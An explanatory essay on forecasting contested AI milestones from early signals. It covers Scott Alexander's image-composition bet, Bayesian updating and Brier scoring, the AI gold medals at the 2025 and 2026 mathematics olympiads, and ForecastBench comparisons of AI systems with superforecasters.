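# Forecasting contested AI milestones from early indicators and partial information

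## What an early signal is and how it changes a forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are often about milestones. A milestone is a stated achievement by AI systems that either has or has not happened by a given date, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or a fleet of driverless cars that injures fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Many milestones are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about what counts as reaching them, whether a system has reached them, or what the achievement shows. Forecasters cannot wait for these disagreements to be settled, so they work from early signals. An early signal is evidence that is available before the outcome is known and bears on what it will be, such as a result on an easier problem, rising test scores, the first months of a deployment, or a partly marked test.

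A forecast also needs a resolution, a ruling on how the question came out under criteria written beforehand. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes betting a reader $100 in June 2022 that within three years AI would master "image compositionality", the ability to put the parts of a described scene together in the right relations. Image models of the time, asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. The bettors agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each, and Alexander would win if at least one image was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts. They also set a deadline of June 1, 2025, and chose a judge in case they disagreed.

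Criteria this concrete make a question answerable, but they also narrow it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example, loosely means an AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasting platforms cannot resolve "reaching AGI" as it stands, so they substitute something narrower and checkable. Narrower targets are easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys that ask about the broad idea. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, adds that a dated forecast means little unless the target is operational and the observations leading up to it are comparable.

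### Three kinds of dispute

People may dispute what counts as reaching a milestone. In September 2026, for example, senior figures at NVIDIA and OpenAI announced that AGI had arrived without defining it. People may also agree on the test but dispute whether it was passed, as when Alexander claimed in September 2022 to have won the image bet and outside graders disagreed. Or they may accept the result but dispute what it shows. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that Alexander eventually won, but denies that AI has mastered compositionality.

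The AGI announcements followed the release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang nor OpenAI's president Greg Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Some proposals are specific. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and would take eight passes as strong evidence of generality. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) describes how the term began in technical papers and has since shifted in meaning. The wording matters a great deal in forecasting. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

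Even a milestone defined by a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for AI systems, can be disputed. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with test software that lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. A question asking whether any model would pass 90% has no answer until someone specifies which software applies.

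Alexander's bet had no such gap, but the parties still disagreed about the facts, so forecasting a question like this partly means predicting how strict the judge will be. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander counted three prompts as passed by Google's Imagen model. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, then had ten people grade the images. Nine accepted the best picture of a robot looking at a cat in a top hat. They split five to five on a llama that was supposed to have a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot in the last prompt looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly passed, and Alexander agreed to wait. There was a smaller disagreement two years later, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored a newer Google model at four out of five, while Alexander counted three.

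By June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed all five prompts, and the judge, the writer known as Gwern, ruled for Alexander. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the ruling but disputed what Alexander inferred from it. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so they or close variants could have entered the training data, and that five familiar prompts are a poor sample of everything "compositionality" covers. Marcus asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a crowded prompt that the model failed, but he compared the failure to a person's limited working memory and considered it a difference of degree. No ruling on the bet could settle this disagreement, which is about using one resolved milestone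 as an early signal of a larger one. Marcus has the stronger argument on that question, since success on known prompts is weaker evidence than success on new ones would be. The arithmetic below can express how much weaker.

### Four kinds of partial information

Early signals differ in how they relate to the outcome, and so in how they can mislead. A precursor result is success at something easier than the milestone or on the way to it. *Artificial Canaries* proposes finding such results by having experts name the milestones that matter in a field and draw a causal graph of which ones lead to which. A milestone early in the graph can then serve as a warning of later ones. A precursor's strength as evidence depends on its link to the later milestone. If systems commonly achieve the precursor and then stall, it is weak evidence, however impressive it looks.

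A trend is a series of measurements that a forecaster extends forward. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions (2026)* reports that several AI researchers, when asked what would change their minds about AI automating AI research, pointed to the "time horizon" estimated by the nonprofit METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, and it has grown exponentially. Extending the curve assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue and that the test's scale stays the same. Costa compared results for the seven systems that METR had measured under both an older and a newer version of its test, and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Seven systems are too few to fix that figure precisely, but joining the two versions into one curve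 would still risk mistaking a change in the test for a change in the models.

Interim and first-deployment results are closer to the outcome. An interim result applies the final measure before the end. In January 2024, Surge AI's team graded newer models on Alexander's five prompts and judged that they passed two, one short of the mark, with seventeen months left before the deadline. A first-deployment result comes from the earliest users or sites, which may differ from later ones, so an encouraging result may reflect unusually keen adopters. A disappointing result may reflect people who have not yet reorganised their work to use the capability. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories trailed adoption by two to four decades, though they doubt that software will follow the same timetable.

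A partly scored sample comes from a test that is finished but not fully marked. First Proof is a set of ten research-level mathematics problems whose solutions the problem-setters had found but not published, and in February 2026 OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, withdrew its earlier confidence in a sixth after experts had looked at it, and left several more under review. A reader who treated five out of six as a success rate would have expected about three more correct proofs among the remaining four, but Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* puts the total at five. There was no reason to treat the first proofs approved as a random sample of the ten. Later that year, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava,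 2026) tested several systems on ten new problems and released the referee reports alongside the results. Scientific American called its protocols more rigorous than those of the February pilot.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far any of these signals should move a forecast. It is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 30% is odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then a single multiplication:

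odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the signal if the milestone will be reached, divided by the probability of seeing it if the milestone will not be reached. If a forecaster starts at 30% and sees a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds double from 0.43 to 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86/1.86, or 46%.

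Imagine 100 similar milestones, of which 30 will be reached and 70 will not. Suppose an early signal appears for 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. The signal then appears for 18 milestones that will be reached and 21 that will not, so a forecaster who sees it should go from 30% to 46% (18 out of 39). Of the 61 milestones without the signal, 12 will be reached, so a forecaster who looked for the signal and did not find it should go from 30% to about 20%. Someone who raises a forecast when a signal appears but doesn't lower it when the signal is absent will end up with forecasts that are too high.

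How far a signal moves a given forecast depends only on the ratio of how often it precedes success to how often it precedes failure. A signal that precedes 90% of successes and 80% of failures has a ratio of 1.125, which raises a 30% forecast to about 33%. A ratio of 5 would raise the same forecast to 68%, and a ratio of 10 would raise it to 81%. The common mistake is to consider how well the signal fits success without considering how often it would have appeared anyway.

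Marcus's objection fits this form. The larger milestone is general mastery of compositionality, again with a starting probability of 30%, and the signal is a pass on Alexander's prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with general mastery would pass 95% of the time, and that a model without it would pass 80% of the time because the prompts are well known. The ratio is about 1.2, and a pass raises the forecast only to 34%. If nobody had published the prompts, that 80% might be 20%, and the same pass would raise the forecast to 67%. Alexander and Marcus could agree on how to judge every image and still disagree about how likely a model without general mastery is to pass.

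The starting probability usually comes from a base rate, the frequency of the outcome among comparable past events, but such events are scarce for AI milestones. Multiplying the odds by a second ratio of 2 would raise the forecast from 46% to 63%, but only if the second signal adds new information. Signals that share a cause partly repeat each other. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative measurements came from a single METR programme.

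### A partly scored test, worked through

Sometimes a forecaster can calculate the effect of a signal instead of guessing a ratio. Suppose a milestone requires a system to pass 70 of 100 tasks, and it has passed 16 of the first 20 marked. It must then pass at least 54 of the remaining 80, and the forecaster can calculate the chance of that.

A system that passes 16 of 20 tasks may have a true success rate of 80%, but a system with a true rate of 70%, or even 65%, could easily get the same result. The forecast has to allow for these lower rates. Assuming a rate of exactly 80% would give the system a probability above 99% of passing the 54 further tasks it needs out of 80.

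Bayes' rule does so by starting from a spread of possible rates. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the marking starts. After 16 passes and 4 failures the rates follow a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, with parameters 17 and 5 (each count plus one). Its mean is 17/22, or 77%. Averaging over all the rates, each weighted by its probability under this curve, gives the beta-binomial distribution for the number of passes among the other 80 tasks:

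P(at least 54 passes) = sum over k from 54 to 80 of C(80, k) × B(17 + k, 85 − k) / B(17, 5) ≈ 0.85

Here C(80, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 80, and B is the beta function. The formula gives a forecast of 85%. Before any tasks were marked, the uniform prior made every total from 0 to 100 equally likely. Since 31 of those 101 totals are at least 70, the forecast was then 31%. Going from 31% to 85% takes a likelihood ratio of about 13, so sixteen passes in twenty is strong evidence if the first twenty tasks resemble the other eighty.

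That assumption often fails. Test designers tend to put easy items first, and graders may mark the clearest answers first. Suppose the later tasks are harder, and the system's success rate on them is 10 percentage points lower than on the first 20, whatever that rate is. The same calculation then gives a 55% chance. If the drop is 15 points, the chance is about 35%, and if it is 20 points, about 18%. The results on the 20 marked tasks are the same in every case, so a forecaster can't use them to tell which drop applies. The forecaster has to find out how the tasks were ordered, or avoid the problem by having graders mark a random selection.

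OpenAI's account of First Proof gives a real example of easy problems being solved first. The model, still in training, solved problems 9 and 10 early on, and OpenAI estimates that it later solved at least three others. A forecast extrapolated from early successes like these would be based on the problems that suited the model best.

### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is one of two common ways to judge forecasts once questions resolve. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

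One example is *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus that asked whether a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, by the end of 2023. Metaculus displays a community forecast of 90%, but the question resolved No, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.9 squared, or 0.81. Alexander reports that prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, had put the chance at 62%, which scores 0.38.

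The miss alone doesn't show that forecasters who say 90% are overconfident, because events given a 90% probability should fail to happen one time in ten. Testing for overconfidence means checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, and a forecaster who knows very little can still be perfectly calibrated. For example, three people might forecast the same 40 milestones, of which 12 come true.

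| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% on all 40 | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on ten, of which nine come true; 10% on thirty, of which three come true | Yes | 0.09 |
| Cleo | 100% on Ben's ten and 0% on Ben's thirty | No | 0.10 |

Ana forecasts 30% for every milestone and is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of them come true. But these forecasts don't help anyone tell which milestones will happen. Ana has no signal with a likelihood ratio other than 1, so Ana's forecasts stay at the base rate. Ben is equally well calibrated and far more useful. Cleo is overconfident, claiming certainty where Ben's 90% and 10% are correct, but scores much better than Ana because Cleo's forecasts sort the milestones nearly as well as possible. The Brier score rewards both calibration and sorting. Calibration alone is little evidence of whether someone can read early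 signals.

Even calibration is hard to establish for AI milestones because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, too few forecasts have resolved. For example, a forecaster who always says 90%, but whose predictions come true only 70% of the time, would still have about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right.

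## The 2025 mathematics olympiad gold medal

A single question can't show whether forecasters are calibrated, but it can show how they respond to each new signal. Few AI milestones are as well documented as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Contestants try to solve three problems in four and a half hours on each of two days. Examiners mark each written proof out of seven, for a maximum score of 42. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warned that medals are an inconsistent measure of an AI system's ability. Roughly the top 8% of students receive gold, so the score needed depends on how hard students find the problems. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven.

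### Forecasts from 2022

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, estimated the chance that an AI would earn gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under the students' time limits. Christiano gave an 8% chance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which a rule fixed in advance usually identified as problem 6.

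Christiano had raised his estimate for gold after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, gold is easier to win in some years, and an AI with four chances might get a set of problems that suited it. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad suggested that a program with good methods for geometry and algebra might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper with no prospect of solving problem 6. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold with exactly 35 points and did not solve problem 6.

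Christiano proposed that the result should change how much weight observers gave each forecaster, with no money at stake. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold would be evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement with a likelihood ratio of 2. Without a gold, the ratio would favour Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1. Christiano also wrote that a win might raise the chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is again a likelihood ratio of 2. A gold won without solving the hardest problem would count for less.

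Other forecasters were more doubtful. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and the median expert gave 8.6%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, lists median predicted dates for the medal that moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The largest revision, of fourteen years, came before any AI was close to a medal, in a year when language models improved much faster than forecasters had expected on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems.

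### A near miss in July 2024

The strongest early signal was Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 25, 2024). Two systems had together solved four of that year's six problems, scoring 28 points, one short of gold. They were AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. People first translated the problems by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. Even with one more point, the result would have exceeded the bet's time limits.

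The main question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, was *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders immediately raised the probability by 20 percentage points after a news article appeared early and was then retracted, and by 30 more after Google DeepMind's announcement. The probability was 69% at the end of that day.

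If the 30-point rise ended at 69%, it began at 39%. The odds then rose from 0.64 (0.39/0.61) to 2.23 (0.69/0.31), so traders treated the announcement as a signal with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. But the retracted article had already reported the same result. If the two rises did not overlap, the price started at 19%, and the likelihood ratio for the article and announcement together was about 9.5.

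The way AlphaProof got its points gave some reason for caution. Its most impressive success was problem 6, which almost no student solved. Epoch AI noted that the model solved it by repeatedly applying the given condition, in a long case-by-case argument that mathematicians would find tedious to read. It failed on problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, where this approach does not seem to work. With a different mix of problems, the same system might have solved only two.

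### Mixed signals before the contest

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were another possible route to gold. After the first, o1, appeared in September 2024, one Manifold trader inferred that an AI might not need special training in mathematics. The price rose another seven points as traders discussed o3-mini, a later model, and reached 82% in about February 2025. When one trader asked what case remained for betting No, another answered that AlphaProof could not do combinatorics, had arguably been lucky with problem 6, and had needed days.

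In February 2025 a news report said that a DeepMind system performed better than IMO gold medallists. A trader on Manifold first thought this covered all IMO problems, then corrected himself or herself, noting that AlphaGeometry 2 had solved 42 of 50 geometry problems set between 2000 and 2024. Another trader pointed out that this was the system behind the silver-level score in July 2024. Anyone who raised a forecast after both announcements had largely counted the same achievement twice.

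The next results, from tests of proof-writing, were discouraging. *Proof or Bluff* (2025) reports that few models scored above 5% on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a national contest with the same format as the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of those available before the problems came out, scored about 25%, and OpenAI's o1-pro averaged 1.2 points out of 42. *Proof or Bluff* concluded that language models were still far from rigorous olympiad-level reasoning. In May, however, Google announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, had solved a medium-hard problem from the same contest.

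Confidence fell on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, a stricter question that covered only the 2025 contest and required the AI to work within the students' time limits. The price was 69% when the question had 142 traders, 52% at 216 and 38% at 318. These prices are in chronological order because the number of traders on a question only grows. The price on the main question was also down to 45% at some point between the release of o1 and the contest.

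Epoch AI forecast the two kinds of system separately. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, and expected a gold to come from grinding through the problems. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, enough for bronze or silver, and a 5% chance that one would produce a qualitatively creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest.

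The last signal came just before the announcements, when public models were tested on the 2025 IMO problems. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on competition problems as soon as organisers release them, before the problems can enter training data. The best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31% (about 13 of 42 points), while gold required 83%. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%.

These results were good evidence about public models but not about the models that would decide the question. OpenAI's entry was an unreleased experimental model, and Noam Brown, a researcher there, said the outcome surprised many people inside the company. Laboratories' best systems are often months ahead of their products, so public models would probably do this badly quite often even if a laboratory had a much better one in private. The poor scores should therefore have lowered the forecast only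 a little.

### Two gold scores and two kinds of grading

On July 19, 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools, no internet, and proofs in ordinary language. In 2021, Wei had predicted that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

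Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had achieved the same score on the same five problems. Willison contrasts this with 2024, when Google had needed custom systems, translation of the problems by hand and up to three days. This time a single model solved the problems within the time limit. The July 2024 result was therefore an accurate early sign of the gold medal but a misleading one about the method, although Epoch AI thought it plausible that AlphaProof's output had helped to train Deep Think.

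The two companies arranged their grading differently. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered. IMO examiners marked its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI ran its own test after seeing its model do well on related tasks. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI recorded a score only when all three agreed. Strict marking mattered because both systems scored 35, the minimum for gold. Forty-six students also finished with that score.

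The mathematician Terence Tao raised a wider concern about tests that competitors arrange for themselves. A team might take more time, let its members confer, submit only the best of several attempts, or withdraw without saying so if nothing worked. He argued that students who might miss bronze under exam conditions could reliably win gold under some of these changes.

One valid success shows that an AI reached 35 points, however many failures went unreported. Those failures matter much more to someone estimating how well a model usually performs. OpenAI published its proofs, and Mowshowitz thought that by then someone would have found any error worth a point. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how many attempts the model had made in parallel or how much computing it had used. Official marking covers only the proofs, so similar questions remain about Google's model, which also had a collection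 of worked solutions and some general hints on IMO problems.

After OpenAI's announcement the main Manifold price jumped to 93%. If gold counts as reached, the earlier forecasts have these Brier scores:

| Forecast of gold by the end of 2025 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano, February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Experts' median, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
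| Yudkowsky, February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold, main question, July 25, 2024 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold, main question, about February 2025 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Manifold, stricter question, before the contest | 38% | 0.38 |

The 2022 forecasts and the last price on the stricter question all score worse than 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%. The February 2025 price scores best, but it would have scored worst if each AI system had lost one mark.

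### How the wording decided the payouts

The main Manifold question had a gap in its rules. In early 2025 traders disagreed about whether a new model could win by scoring gold on the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. One argued that this would prove the ability existed. Another pointed to the requirement that the AI be built before the contest. Christiano settled the matter by ruling that only the 2025 olympiad now counted. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) noted in June that he had thoroughly explained how the question should resolve. This removed one source of doubt before there was any result.

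Other questions were about public models, and the July announcements did not help their Yes bettors. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved No on July 29, ten days after OpenAI's announcement. Its creator relied on MathArena's tests, in which no public model came close to gold. Soon after the contest, two researchers, Huang and Yang, reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach gold with scaffolding, meaning prompts and software that make a model check and revise its own work. On Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, a trader objected that the researchers had given small hints on two problems and had not published the scaffolding before the contest. The creator of the question that resolved No also worried that knowledge of the solutions might leak into the design of the prompts, and offered Yes bettors a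 refund of twice what a Yes resolution would have paid them if one prompting method took an existing model to gold in 2025 and to gold or near it in 2026.

The largest sums depended on two outside bodies, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize. Polymarket, which takes real money, drew about $1 million in trading on whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Its rules required at least one of these bodies to show that an AI had won its challenge or prize. According to the Oxford Mathematical Institute, the AIMO grand prize of $5 million is for the first publicly shared model capable of gold. The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither met these conditions.

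Polymarket's question therefore appears to have resolved No, since its final trades priced Yes at 0.1 cents and No at 99.9 cents. Dolinar's public confirmation of a gold-level score made no difference because the IMO was not one of the named sources. Yudkowsky had recognized this kind of risk years earlier, when he called the open-source condition in the Grand Challenge's rules a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and forecast the technical capability instead.

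The market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year* on Kalshi, another real-money exchange, relied on the Grand Challenge committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. These rules may explain much of a gap that puzzled forecasters. A commenter on Manifold had observed that real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was near 70%. The gap need not reflect a disagreement about AI, because a trader could consistently have believed both prices by expecting a private laboratory to reach gold and neither prize body to recognise it.

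Polymarket opened a new question in November 2025, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, with the same two bodies as judges. Its price implied an 82% chance when total volume was about $6,000, but only 22% by the time volume reached $10,000. Gold-level systems already existed, so most of that fall probably reflects what traders thought the prize bodies would do.

### What the medal revealed about ability

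Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) accepts the scores but argues that they reveal little about whether AI had gained any new mathematical ability. Greg Burnham, who also wrote the group's earlier forecasts, based the argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five solved problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, all easy to medium, and the unsolved one 50, or "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

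AI systems had already solved harder problems. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 in the spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Burnham also read the new proofs and found little that looked creative. Substituting obvious values, such as prime numbers, into the given condition is enough to solve problem 3. In problem 1, a student can see in one step that removing a line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, but the models needed paragraphs of algebra.

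In Bayesian terms, Burnham's claim is that the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A model with a new ability that still could not solve the brutal problem would have scored five out of six, and so would a model that used old abilities more reliably. Burnham did credit the systems with being more reliable, since each had only one submission and left no logical gaps in five long proofs that software could not check.

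Burnham's forecasts fit this conclusion poorly. Burnham gave a 5% chance that any language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, and both models solved problem 3. Burnham could reasonably answer that this problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of students solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in a decade. But language models also exceeded the three solutions to which Burnham gave a 60% chance, and Burnham conceded on the day that their progress at proofs had come sooner than expected. The forecaster TheBayesian wrote in *TheBayesian's Shortform* that a gold from Google was no great surprise on such easy problems, since the 2024 systems might have managed it too, but that a gold from a general language model was surprising.

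A later experiment gave the same model harder problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Google's researchers had human experts mark proofs from several versions of Gemini on an advanced set made up of new problems and problems from two earlier contests. The scores, as percentages, were:

| System | Whole set | New problems | IMO 2024 | USA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6 | 15.9 | 7.1 | 33.3 |
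| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's scaffolding | 24.8 | 17.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6 | 31.7 | 40.5 | 52.4 |
| Deep Think, gold-medal version | 65.7 | 61.1 | 76.2 | 69.0 |

The gold-medal version was far better than the public model, and memory of published solutions can't explain its lead on new problems. Its 76.2% on the 2024 problems equals 32 points out of 42, three more than gold required that year. Scaffolding added less than two points on the new problems. This small gain weakens one of Burnham's supporting points, that Huang and Yang's result suggested an existing model could reach gold without further training. It also supports the Manifold creator who ruled No.

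Google built this test and its own model came first, so an independent version would be more convincing. The results still suggest that Burnham was right about the exam and that a reader who took the article's title as a verdict on the models would have been wrong. The 2025 exam had almost no problems between medium and extremely hard, so scores on it could not reflect a large improvement that had taken place. Some of that improvement could be in reliability, because average scores rise when a model more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally.

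People also disagreed about what the medal implied for research. In the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI's AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, Junehyuk Jung, a Brown University mathematician and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London thought it was entirely unclear whether success with school techniques would carry over to research, recalling that an IMO gold had not made a new undergraduate useful to Cambridge's research mathematicians. AI systems have since solved open research problems, so Jung was right about the direction. Buzzard's analogy was a sensible base rate for people, but a weak guide to systems that can improve substantially within months.

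### Perfect scores in 2026

AI models clearly reached the gold-medal standard at the next olympiad, held in Shanghai in July 2026. On July 22, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from RedNote, the Chinese social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports a perfect score for Huawei as well. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules barred human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

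As in 2025, other results came from private tests. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 out of 42 for each. Das's test is weaker evidence than official grading, but six perfect scores are hard to attribute to lenient marking or a lucky choice of problems.

A perfect score requires solving the hardest problem, and Christiano had put the chance of an AI doing that by the end of 2025 at 4%. If the deadline had been one contest later, in 2026, the same forecast would have received a Brier score of 0.92 instead of a nearly perfect 0.002.

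## AI systems against the best human forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts, and people disagree about whether they have caught up with superforecasters. Many early signals about this milestone have accumulated, because new scores on the main test come out every night while some of its questions stay open for years.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). It contains only questions about the future, so that no answer could already be in a model's training data. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every model, and the best models did only about as well as the median member of the public.

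### How ForecastBench compares forecasters

Every two weeks FRI releases 500 questions, half of them dataset questions and half market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, economic figures and counts of protests. Each has several deadlines, and the original design had eight, from seven days to ten years away. Market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a platform run by RAND. Forecasters on the main leaderboard can see the platform's probability, usually from ten days before forecasts are due. The two kinds of question count equally towards the overall score (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

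The human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the benchmark's public data and found that 57 of the 90 market questions in that set had resolved by August 2026.

Current models answer different questions, so FRI has to allow for some sets being harder than others. The adjustment, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets it out, is:

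adjusted score = Brier score on the question − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

A market question's difficulty is the Brier score of the platform's own probability on the day forecasts were due. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the platforms averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters were better by 0.0173. Subtracting that from 0.0769, the average difficulty of all market questions in August 2026, gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of 0.0596.

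Dataset questions have no market price to compare forecasts against, so FRI fits a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill. If a 2024 AI model answered the same questions as the superforecasters, and a 2025 model answered some of the same questions as the 2024 model, the two overlaps link the 2025 model to the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, the leading model in October 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so FRI could compare them only through intermediate models. In FRI's simulations, which Dominus summarises, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. This is a good reason to adjust the scores, but a simulation can't measure how much error has built up over two years of real links.

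FRI also waits before adding new systems to its leaderboards. A system joins a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually about ten days after it submits forecasts. It joins the main leaderboard, which also counts market questions, after 50 days.

### Projected dates for parity

FRI projected when AI would match superforecasters by fitting a straight line to the scores of the best models over time. In October 2025 the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101, and the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) updated the projection. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, March 2026) updated it again and introduced the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score).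 A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on the index, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

| Projection | Central date for parity | 95% interval | Implied chance of parity by mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | 24% |
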